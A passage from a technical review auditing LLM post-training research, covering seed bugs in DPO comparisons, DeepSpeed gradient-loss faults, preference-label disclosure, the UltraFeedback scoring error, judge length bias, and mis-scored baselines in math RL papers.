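The 22.2-point lead over HPT is not a controlled measurement, because the three copied scores come from papers that used a different chat template, the fixed text placed around each question. The comparison with ReLIFT and LUFFY does not have this problem, and it shows a lead of at least 28 points. Limozin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for such large gaps, which is that Llama starts out weak in mathematics, so a mixed-policy run gets few correct answers to reward. LUFFY and ReLIFT never earned more than 30 percent of the possible reward during training, while the RL stage after SFT started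 at about 60 percent.

The team's rerun of LUFFY scored below the published figure, so this reproduced baseline may also be weak. That would affect the 3.8-point lead on Qwen only if a better run of LUFFY had outscored SRFT.

Limozin and colleagues tested two models of similar size and trained them only on mathematics. They point out that mixed-policy training might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. None of the five papers reports that experiment, because their methods were meant to replace the two-stage recipe. The audit therefore refutes the published comparisons but does not show that mixing imitation and RL is useless.

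### Five seeds that were one run

A software fault can also distort error bars. While comparing DPO with its variants, Li found that runs with different seeds produced identical models.

The seed normally affects fine-tuning through the order of the training examples, since the starting weights are already fixed. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets that order, using a seed of 0 unless the surrounding code supplies another. Li's framework did not pass its seed to the sampler, so DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18 percent with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

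The three runs of KTO were identical, as were the three runs of DPO, so the two methods had in effect been compared only once. Identical runs give an error bar of zero, which makes any difference between methods look certain. KTO's original score was 51.71, half a point above DPO's, and the repeated runs would seem to confirm that KTO was better.

Li repaired the code and retrained five methods with three working seeds each. The 15 runs took about five GPU-hours and cost about $15 at the price Li gives.

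| Method, 1.5B model | Original score | New mean | Lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 54.36 | 53.90, 55.19 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 52.01, 52.54 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 48.90, 53.22 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 48.22, 49.58 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 36.85, 41.09 |

The ranking stayed the same, but some of the gaps changed. SimPO now trailed DPO by 10.4 points, up from 7.7. All five original scores were above the new means, perhaps because one favorable ordering of the data had helped every method.

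The new error bars are also too small. Li calculates standard deviations by dividing by the number of seeds, but an estimate from a sample should use one less than that number. With three seeds, this understates the spread by about 18 percent. On the 3B model, DPO scored 16.45 with one seed and 12.43 with the other, and Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 instead of 2.84.

The 7B scores still have the fault because they come from before the repair, and several have an error of ±0.0. Li trained those models with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to a frozen model. These weights normally start at random values, so identical results suggest that the seed failed to reach their initialization as well as the sampler.

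In the study of 20 loss functions, Li reports that 12 each had exactly the same final loss with all five seeds and attributes this to the sampler. Yet the results table gives every loss function a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points in accuracy. Identical models that always choose the most probable token should give almost identical answers, so the variation must have another source, which Li does not identify. The significance tests depend on those standard deviations, but SimPO's poor result does not, because its best score with a working seed was seven points below DPO's worst.

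Li found the fault, published it and paid for new runs, which is more than most teams do. The fault was also easy to spot, because runs with two different seeds gave results that were identical to the last decimal place.

### Could the same faults have affected preference training?

The two faults behind the weak mathematics baselines do not extend equally to preference optimization. The averaging fault should not affect DPO in the same form, because DPO computes one loss per preference pair rather than per token. If every micro-batch has the same number of pairs, the mean of the micro-batch means equals the overall mean. In its documentation, Fireworks AI, a company that offers model training, likewise recommends dividing by the number of tokens for SFT but by the number of sequences for DPO and ORPO.

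The DeepSpeed fault is more worrying, because it loses gradients whatever the loss function. A preference training run could have been affected if it met all of these conditions:

- It used DeepSpeed 0.15.2 or later, but earlier than 0.19.0.
- It used ZeRO stage 1 or 2. ZeRO is DeepSpeed's scheme for dividing memory among GPUs, and stage 3 has separate code.
- It offloaded the optimizer to the CPU.
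- It accumulated gradients over several micro-batches.

Preference training often meets the last condition. For example, a batch of 128 pairs needs eight micro-batches if eight GPUs each process two pairs at a time. With the fault, only 16 or 32 of the 128 pairs would influence each update. Offloading is most useful to teams with little GPU memory, so small university groups were probably at greater risk than large laboratories.

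Dates and settings rule out the newer error in some comparisons between DPO and its variants. The original DPO and SimPO experiments came before version 0.15.2, although the older error in the same code could still have affected them. Li avoided the newer error by using ZeRO stage 3. For many papers from 2025 and early 2026, readers can't tell whether the error affected the results, because the paper doesn't state the ZeRO stage or whether the team used offloading.

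Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the fault's effect on DPO or PPO. The five-point loss in mathematics is a poor guide because it comes from SFT on long solutions, with a much higher learning rate than DPO uses. A simple experiment would train DPO with offloading in versions 0.18.9 and 0.19.0, using the same pairs and seeds, and include a run without offloading as a control.

The fault may well affect comparisons between preference optimization methods less than it affected those in mathematics, because teams often train DPO and its variants with the same library and settings. But DPO needs more memory than SimPO, so a team might have to offload the optimizer for DPO alone, and the fault would then weaken only the baseline. There is no evidence that this has happened, but readers could not detect it from a paper that reported only a shared batch size of 128.

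A fault in the SFT stage could cause a different distortion. A weakened SFT model would handicap all the methods that start from it, but the gain from preference training over SFT could look too large. One-stage ORPO, which starts from the pretrained model, would have an unfair advantage over DPO.

### What a methods section could have revealed

Researchers who did not know about the DeepSpeed fault could not have reported it in their methods sections. Even the batch size they reported would have differed from the effective batch size, though they had no reason to doubt the stated figure.

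When somebody finds a fault in training software, readers could quickly check whether a baseline was at risk if the paper reported the library version, the ZeRO stage, the use of offloading and the number of micro-batches. Without these details, Limozin and colleagues had to guess about ReLIFT and HPT. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues reported even the library version.

The effective batch size, which papers usually report, does not fully specify a training run. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes another silent fault, in which the GPUs failed to share the gradient of the last micro-batch properly. In a test on a small model with two GPUs, two runs used the same seed, data order and effective batch size of 64, but one processed two examples per GPU at a time and the other eight. Their final training losses differed by 0.103 before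 the repair and by 0.0002 after it.

One check that can catch such faults before publication is to compute an update with the whole batch and again with the batch split up. The results should match apart from rounding. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, which repaired a related fault, used a similar comparison on a three-layer network. Before the repair, some weights differed from the correct run by 0.002, about twice the learning rate. Afterwards, the largest difference was less than a hundred-millionth. Such a test needs only two GPUs and a toy model, and DeepSpeed now includes one for the fault that Limozin found.

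A more general check is to train the baseline once in an independent library, as Limozin and colleagues recommend. This can catch errors that nobody has thought to test for, and it would have exposed the five-point gap in the mathematics baseline. It requires at least one extra training run, and a difference in results does not show which library is wrong. Two libraries can also share a fault if both depend on the same component. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory both use DeepSpeed, so a team that checked one against the other could have gotten two wrong scores that closely agreed.

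## Audits of preference data and unreleased labelling procedures

Even with correct software and thorough tuning, a baseline depends on its preference labels. For each pair of responses, a labeller has decided which one DPO should make more likely and which less likely. If one labeller likes detailed answers and another likes short ones, running the same code on the same responses will produce two different models, depending on whose labels are used.

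Results from the SimPO project show that the choice of labeller can change which method scores higher. In the Llama-3 Instruct setup, Meng and colleagues first labelled their pairs with PairRM and later with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.3 percent with PairRM's labels and 48.2 percent with ArmoRM's. SimPO scored 44.7 percent with PairRM's labels, which is 4.4 points above DPO with the same labels but 3.5 points below DPO with ArmoRM's. The description "DPO trained on UltraFeedback prompts" fits both DPO models, so readers could not tell from it which labels were used.

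### What a reader needs to know about the labels

If people labelled the pairs, a reader needs to know:

- what instructions they had, and whether these changed during the project
- who they were, and how the team recruited and trained them
- how often two of them agreed about the same pair
- what the team did with ties, and with pairs in which both responses were bad

If a model labelled the preference data, the reader needs the model's exact version, its prompt, and the rules that turned its output into scores and the scores into pairs.

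Agreement gives a rough idea of how noisy the labels are. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

Agreement of 73 percent would then mean that each labeller is wrong about 16 percent of the time. In practice, labellers often disagree because of taste rather than error, but DPO cannot distinguish the two.

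Tied ratings matter because DPO needs a winner in every pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) points out that two responses can both score 3 out of 5 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. A team can drop such pairs, break the tie with another score, or pick the winner at random, and each option produces a different dataset.

The pairing rule matters too. If four responses score 9, 8, 5 and 2, pairing the best with the worst gives a gap of 7 points. Pairing the best with one of the other three at random gives an average gap of 4, and a third of the time the gap is only 1.

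### What projects have disclosed

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that people often credited reward models with the success of chatbots, yet developers published very little about how they trained or tested them. Outsiders can look for flaws in a closed chatbot by talking to it, but they can't do the same with a private reward model. Teams also tended to report a reward model's final accuracy without the learning curves that are customary in reinforcement learning.

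Lambert and colleagues listed questions that developers should answer about their labellers, such as whether paid workers follow the instructions or their own values, whether labelling hundreds of similar pairs changes their preferences, and whether the team treats disagreement as noise or as information. They also warned that DPO could make these choices harder to inspect, because it leaves no separate reward model to examine.

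The paper argues from examples and does not count how many projects withheld each kind of information. Part of it is out of date because PairRM, ArmoRM and many other reward models are now public, but its questions about human labellers still apply.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz and colleagues (2023) reviewed five years of experiments in which people judged the output of language systems. They estimated that outsiders could repeat only about 5 percent of them from public information, and about 20 percent with the original authors' help. These experiments tested finished systems rather than producing training data, so the figures may not apply exactly to preference labelling, but anyone repeating a labelling project would need much the same information.

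Disclosure in preference training varies widely, as six well-known projects show:

| Project | Who or what labelled | Preference pairs | Instructions or judge prompt | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | Contractors | Released | Published | About 77% with researchers |
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | Not released | Published | About 73% between labellers |
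| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | Crowdworkers | Released | Described; left much to workers' judgement | About 63% with researchers |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Mainly GPT-4o | Released | Published | Not applicable |
| OLMo 3, reasoning models (2025) | No judge; larger model's response is chosen | Released | None needed | Not applicable |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Language model | Released, with scored candidates | Published | Alternative judges compared |

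The InstructGPT paper includes instructions OpenAI gave its labellers, but OpenAI didn't release the comparisons they made. Anthropic released its comparisons, but the public files contain only the text of the chosen and rejected conversations. They lack the worker codes included in OpenAI's summarization data, so nobody can use the files to find a labeller who misunderstood the task.

According to Lambert and colleagues, the InstructGPT labellers scored and ranked a group of responses, while Anthropic's workers chose between two. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, but these are not independent judgements, so pair counts from the two projects are not comparable.

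A labelling procedure can be very simple to specify. For OLMo 3's reasoning models, the developers paired a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model and always labelled the large model's response as chosen. To reproduce this procedure, a reader needs only the names of the two models and the generation settings.

The Apertus release is the most useful of the six for testing other labelling rules. Xu and colleagues published both the pairs and the larger pool of scored responses used to build them, so anyone can build new pairs from the same scores, for example by pairing the best response with the second best. The appendices cover the judge's prompts, the models that wrote the responses, the distribution of scores, and the effects of simplifying the judging criteria or changing the judge.

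### The UltraFeedback scoring error

UltraFeedback is the dataset behind many of the comparisons between DPO and its variants. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, wrote a critique of it, and gave it an overall score out of 10. Zephyr's developers used the overall score to build their preference pairs, taking the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three.

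In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that made data-labelling tools, sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen response, read the ones at the top, and found some bad answers. In the documentation for Argilla's own model, Notus, dvilasuero describes highly negative critiques alongside very high scores, in most cases a perfect 10. In a GitHub bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, dvsrepo (2023) attributes the mismatch to responses that GPT-4 had given the lowest score, 1 or less, but that appeared in the dataset with 10, 8.0 or 7.5.

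Suppose GPT-4 scored four responses 1, 6, 7 and 8. If the 1 became a 10, the worst response would become the chosen one. DPO would then train the model to prefer it to a better response, whichever of the other three was drawn at random as the rejected one.

Argilla first found hundreds of such cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. If each was in a different pair, about 3 percent of the pairs were affected. A reversed pair does more harm than a missing one because it also cancels a correct pair. Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO training, so reversing 3 percent of otherwise similar pairs reduces the net gradient in the correct direction by 6 percent. The real effect could be larger, since the affected responses were among the worst in the dataset.

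Zephyr-7B-beta was trained on the affected pairs. The DPO versions of Tülu 2, which came out a few weeks later and also used UltraFeedback, probably were too. These models convinced many researchers that DPO worked, so the error clearly did not prevent DPO from working, but it may have made DPO look weaker than it was.

Nobody appears to have published a training run that repairs only the faulty scores. Argilla instead changed the scoring rule, ranking responses by the average of GPT-4's four ratings. According to Argilla, Notus used the same DPO approach as Zephyr and scored higher on AlpacaEval and a set of academic benchmarks, but about the same on MT-Bench. The gain combines the effects of removing the error and changing the rule.

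Under the new rule, the chosen response was different for about half of the prompts, although the error can account for only about 3 percent. The overall score and the average rating both came from GPT-4, and either would be a reasonable way to choose the better response. If a paper states only that GPT-4 labelled the pairs, readers therefore cannot tell which response was chosen for about half of the prompts.

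The many changes had a surprisingly modest effect on the benchmarks. One likely reason is that the two rules often disagreed about which of two good responses was better, which matters less than confusing a good response with a bad one.

Argilla could find the error because the UltraFeedback team had released the critiques and all the separate ratings. From the chosen and rejected texts alone, a reader might have noticed some odd pairs but could not have traced them to a corrupted score. The team later corrected the dataset, so "UltraFeedback" can mean the faulty scores, the corrected scores or Argilla's averages, and a paper needs to state which version it used. Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's procedure for their Base setups but do not specify the dataset's version. The error could not have affected their Instruct setups, which used only the prompts from UltraFeedback.

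Versions of UltraFeedback also differ in their prompts. The original included 811 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and cleaned versions leave them out. Meng and colleagues found that preference training raised TruthfulQA scores by more than ten points in some cases, and suggested that the training data contain examples that emphasize truthfulness. If their version included the 811 questions, some of the gain could come from training on the test questions.

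### How a new labeller changed the SimPO comparison

The change from PairRM to ArmoRM affected all nine methods that Meng and colleagues compared, but by very different amounts. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the change on Arena-Hard in the last column:

| Method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Change | Change on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 | +2.7 |
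| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | +6.9 | +2.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 | +2.6 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | +11.2 | +6.1 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 | +6.6 | +2.3 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | +9.6 | +2.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 33.9 | +7.0 | +3.1 |

The median gain was 7.0 points, more than any lead over DPO that the SimPO paper reports in its four original setups. Some rankings also changed. KTO led ORPO by 4.6 points with the old labels and trailed it by 4.0 with the new ones. On Arena-Hard, SimPO had led IPO by 3.3 points, but with the new labels IPO was 0.1 ahead.

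Meng and colleagues concluded that differences between methods become less pronounced as the data improve. The range of length-controlled win rates did narrow among the best four methods, from 9.1 points to 6.9, but it widened slightly across all nine, from 17.8 to 19.8.

The labels may not be the only cause of these changes, because the team also raised SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ when they changed the labeller. They don't list DPO's settings in either round, so its 7.9 points may also come partly from extra tuning. KTO's small gain might mean that it benefits less from better labels, or only that its settings did not suit the new pairs.

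The same team later trained the same starting model with SimPO at several learning rates, apparently on the ArmoRM pairs, since the best result matches the 53.7 in the table. Halving the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-7 lowered the score to 44.6. A suboptimal learning rate could therefore have hidden the whole benefit of the new labeller.

The lower learning rate better preserved the model's mathematical ability, though. The model that scored 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2 answered 57.4 percent of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 77.0 percent for the model trained at 5e-7 and 78.5 percent for the starting model. ArmoRM's labels raised the model's scores from a GPT-4 judge, but those scores do not show that the model improved in general.

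Training SimPO once with the old settings on the new pairs and once with the new settings on the old pairs would show how much of its gain came from the labels. DPO would need the same two runs, which would first require publishing its settings. About 61,800 of the new ArmoRM-labelled pairs are available on the research group's Hugging Face page, Princeton NLP, along with models trained by DPO, SimPO and several other methods. At the training times Liao and colleagues measured, the two SimPO runs would take about 12 hours on four graphics processors.

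### Auditing open datasets with a reward model

Few teams can afford to have people check hundreds of thousands of pairs, so recent audits use models. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model called FsfairX to score both responses in every pair from five open datasets, then counted how often the chosen response scored higher. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and the data for Tülu 3, it scored higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The rate was higher for the fifth, a set of programming examples, perhaps because errors in code are easier to recognize.

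It would be wrong to conclude that 20 to 30 percent of the labels are mistakes, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If the labels are right with probability $p$ and the reward model with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Agreement of 75 percent is consistent with perfect labels if the reward model is right 75 percent of the time. If the reward model were right 90 percent of the time, the same agreement would mean that about 19 percent of the labels were wrong. Lambert and colleagues found that reward models from 2020 to 2022 agreed with people roughly 60 to 75 percent of the time. FsfairX is newer and probably better, but its accuracy on these particular pairs is unknown. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to FsfairX but would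 not reveal a bias that the two models share.

They also trained eight models on each dataset with the same settings and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. These are the scores for three of the models:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | SmolLM-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| Tülu 3 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
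| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.9 |

The Tülu 3 pairs came first on all eight models. The order of the other datasets depended on the starting model. The ORPO mix, a dataset named after the method, beat UltraFeedback on Llama but trailed it by almost four points on SmolLM, where it did worse than no preference training. Ivison and colleagues also found large differences between the 14 datasets they compared. In both studies, fixed training settings may have suited some datasets better than others. Dataset size may also have contributed to the differences in the eight-model comparison, since Tülu 3 has about 270,000 pairs and the ORPO mix has only about 40,000.

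Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five existing ones. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a label that matched the reward model's ranking, and removed duplicates. The first version had 37 percent fewer pairs than the Tülu 3 data, but Llama scored about the same when trained on either (54.2 with UltraMix and 54.0 with Tülu 3). This suggests a large share of the Tülu 3 pairs contributed little, although UltraMix also drew on the other four datasets.

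The final version of UltraMix scored 56.0 on Llama, but part of that gain may come from tuning the dataset to the benchmarks. The team added mathematics, programming and instruction-following examples after seeing the first version do badly on benchmarks for those skills. UltraMix also beat the Tülu 3 pairs on the other seven models, so the gain is not specific to Llama, but these comparisons used the same benchmarks and so don't rule out tuning.

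Some disagreements about labels have no correct answer. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines what happens when UltraFeedback's four ratings are reduced to one binary label. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, someone has to decide which quality matters more, and the label does not record that decision. The study re-scored 500 random items to test whether the labels reflect a general idea of quality or one of several reasonable ways to settle such conflicts. Two teams that weigh safety differently could both label carefully and still produce DPO baselines that behave differently on risky requests.

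Indirect evidence also suggests that the older datasets are noisy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites a 2024 experiment that used either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's data to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to judge responses. The model was right on less than 55 percent of a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, hardly better than guessing. The paper attributes this to noisy labels, but a small model might struggle with difficult comparisons even after training on good labels.

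### Reasons for keeping procedures private

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, since preference pairs are expensive to collect and competitors could learn from detailed instructions what a company wants its product to do. Djuhera and colleagues name intellectual property and licensing restrictions as common reasons why developers keep their data private. Companies have a stronger case for withholding the pairs than for withholding everything else. OpenAI, for example, published its InstructGPT instructions and agreement rates without releasing the comparisons.

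Privacy is a serious concern when people do the labelling. A worker's choices across thousands of conversations about politics, religion or sex could reveal a lot about them, even if they are identified only by a code number. The prompts can be sensitive too, since many of those used for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers. But a company can protect privacy and still publish its instructions, the average agreement between labellers and how it handled ties.

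A developer's contract with a labelling company, or with the provider of a model used as a judge, can restrict what the developer releases. Some providers forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing systems, which makes it risky to publish a dataset based on that output. The Apertus team excluded restrictively licensed material from training. This made a full release possible, but the team had to do without some useful data.

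Protecting workers and trade secrets is not a reason to withhold the labelling procedure in most academic comparisons of DPO and its variants. A university team that labels public prompts with PairRM or ArmoRM can name the reward model's version, disclose its tie-breaking rule and release every score. Releasing the scores is especially important when the judge is a closed model such as GPT-4o, because its provider may withdraw that version, after which nobody can reproduce the labels from the prompt alone.

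## Audits of evaluation: judges, prompts and sampling settings

A team can train a baseline on good labels with correct software and still score it unfairly. On chat benchmarks, the judge may prefer longer answers regardless of their content. Mathematics benchmarks have answer keys, but a model can still lose points for writing a correct answer in the wrong format, or because the team sampled at an unsuitable temperature.

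### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's advantage over SFT came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). They grouped the responses by length and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group. In a separate experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they were to a target length.

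| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT and then PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward came within two points of ordinary PPO on all three datasets, too small a gap to separate them with 500 prompts per dataset. But PPO did more than add words, since on WebGPT the model trained only for length won more often than the longest-of-eight method with shorter responses (118 tokens against 141). The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is also uncertain, because few SFT and PPO responses had similar lengths, and it rose to 15 percent with a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Still, a win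 over SFT in such a test is weak evidence that the reward model had learned much beyond length.

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length with a regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the opponent $b$ on prompt $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{len}}/s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

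The $\theta$ terms stand for the general quality of the two models, and the last term for how hard the prompt is. In the middle term, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's choice. Dubois and colleagues fit the formula and then set the middle term to zero to get the length-controlled win rate. If $\phi$ is 1 and the answers of two equally good models differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins 68 percent of the time before the correction and 50 percent after it.

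The correction greatly reduced the effect of length on GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. The raw rate ranged from 22.9 percent when the prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3 percent when it asked for detail, while the corrected rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction narrowed the spread less for some other models. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6 to 33.8 percent, a spread of 12.2 points compared with 13.8 before. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a Llama-3-8B model trained with a version of DPO. The model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23 and 29 percent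 when only the requested length changed, a range almost as wide as SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on Mistral-7B.

Judges have weaknesses besides a bias toward length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent by giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. This shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee a useful model, although ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such an answer.

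### When scores from two papers can share a table

Teams now sometimes replace the official judge. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They had good reasons to, because in AlpacaEval's own test of judges, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. It also had a higher rank correlation (0.95, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4 Turbo) and cost about one thirty-sixth as much.

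The team reused the preference pairs and hyperparameters of the SimPO project, so some of their baselines should closely resemble models that Meng and colleagues had scored with GPT-4 Turbo. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Model | Meng and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Xiao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Mistral Base, length-controlled | 15.1 | 12.9 | −2.2 |
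| SimPO, Mistral Base, length-controlled | 21.5 | 20.0 | −1.5 |
| DPO, Llama-3 Instruct (ArmoRM labels), length-controlled | 48.2 | 65.9 | +17.7 |
| DPO, Llama-3 Instruct (ArmoRM labels), raw | 47.5 | 63.3 | +15.8 |

If a third team copied the 48.2 into its table and used DeepSeek-V3 to score the DPO model that Xiao and colleagues trained, the table would show a gain of 17.7 points even though both models were trained with DPO. Subtracting a constant would not correct this, because the Mistral scores fell under DeepSeek-V3 instead of rising. GPT-4 Turbo may favor its own answers, which this benchmark compares each model against, but that would not explain the drop in the Mistral scores.

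The models in the two columns come from separate training runs, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Scoring one set of saved answers with both judges would isolate the judge's effect. Without such a check, AlpacaEval 2 scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same judge version, judge prompt, opponent's answers and type of win rate. The length correction also depends on the judge, because researchers fit $\phi$ to that judge's decisions.

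Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring DPO, SimPO and their new method, POET, with the same judge. POET cuts both responses in each preference pair to the length of the shorter one. The result still depends on the measure. On Llama-3 Instruct, adding POET to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.5 points but lowered the raw win rate by 5.1 and the Arena-Hard score by 7.2, and it made answers about a fifth shorter. The team attributes the lower raw win rate to the judge's preference for long answers, which is plausible, but the shorter answers may also have left out something that mattered on Arena-Hard's technical questions.

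Xiao and colleagues also list the DPO settings that Meng and colleagues left out of the SimPO paper. They used $\beta = 0.01$ in all four of their setups and say they followed Meng and colleagues. If so, DPO's best $\beta$ in the SimPO comparison was the lowest value searched.

### One question in thirty

The clearest measurements of how sampling settings affect scores come from research on reinforcement learning for mathematics problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models under the same conditions. One of their benchmarks, the AIME'24 mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth about 3.3 percentage points.

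Models that sample their answers get a slightly different set of questions right each time. Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the sampling seed and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Their final results, which use settings tuned for each model, mostly vary less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that many teams start from, averaged 28.7 on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8, or about one and a half questions. The difference between two single runs of this model would have a standard deviation of $4.8\sqrt{2}$, or 6.8 points. If each score were instead the average of ten runs, that would fall to 2.1.

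Other choices at the scoring stage could matter as much as the seed:

- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8 points.
- Running the same evaluation on different computing clusters moved AIME'24 scores by up to 8 points.
- Switching between two evaluation libraries lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7 and left another's unchanged at 26.6.

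A low limit on answer length also cut scores, because models ran out of space before they finished. Chat models did worse without their usual template, though the base Qwen2.5-Math models may do better when given the question alone. A team that finds the best temperature and template for its new model and reuses them for the baseline has in effect tuned only the new model.

Several published gains disappeared in the new tests. The Open-RS developers had reported large improvements over R1-Distill, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured their three models at 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, compared with 28.7 for R1-Distill. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, did improve, to 37.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues also count STILL-3 among the failures. That seems harsh for AIME'24, where its six-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors by the figures in their table, but on AIME'25 its lead was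 only 1.7 points.

Some problems with a benchmark remain even with more seeds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that models trained on a benchmark's training questions scored almost as high as models trained directly on its test questions. They conclude that current benchmarks cannot reliably detect further progress in reinforcement learning.

### Untrained models with scores that were too low

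In many papers on reasoning, the baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. This baseline needs no further training or tuning, so only its scoring can go wrong. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers with the official figures for the Qwen models or with those from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the seven, the reported starting score was well below the comparison figure. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

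*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. It reported that the model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3 for the same model.

| Reward | Reported gain | Final score | Final score minus 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | +14.2 |
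| Agreement with the model's majority answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | +12.2 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | +9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| Answer in the required format | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

Another paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6, according to a secondhand summary, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7 for the same model before training, which would cut the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. The summary attributes the discrepancy to an unsuitable temperature and differences between the tests before and after training.

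Answer format is probably the easiest cause to understand. A scoring program looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, but before reinforcement learning a model often puts it elsewhere. Training quickly teaches the model to use the box, which raises its score even if it is no better at mathematics. A few worked examples in the prompt can teach the same habit without any training. Chandak and colleagues also list poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and different limits on answer length as causes.

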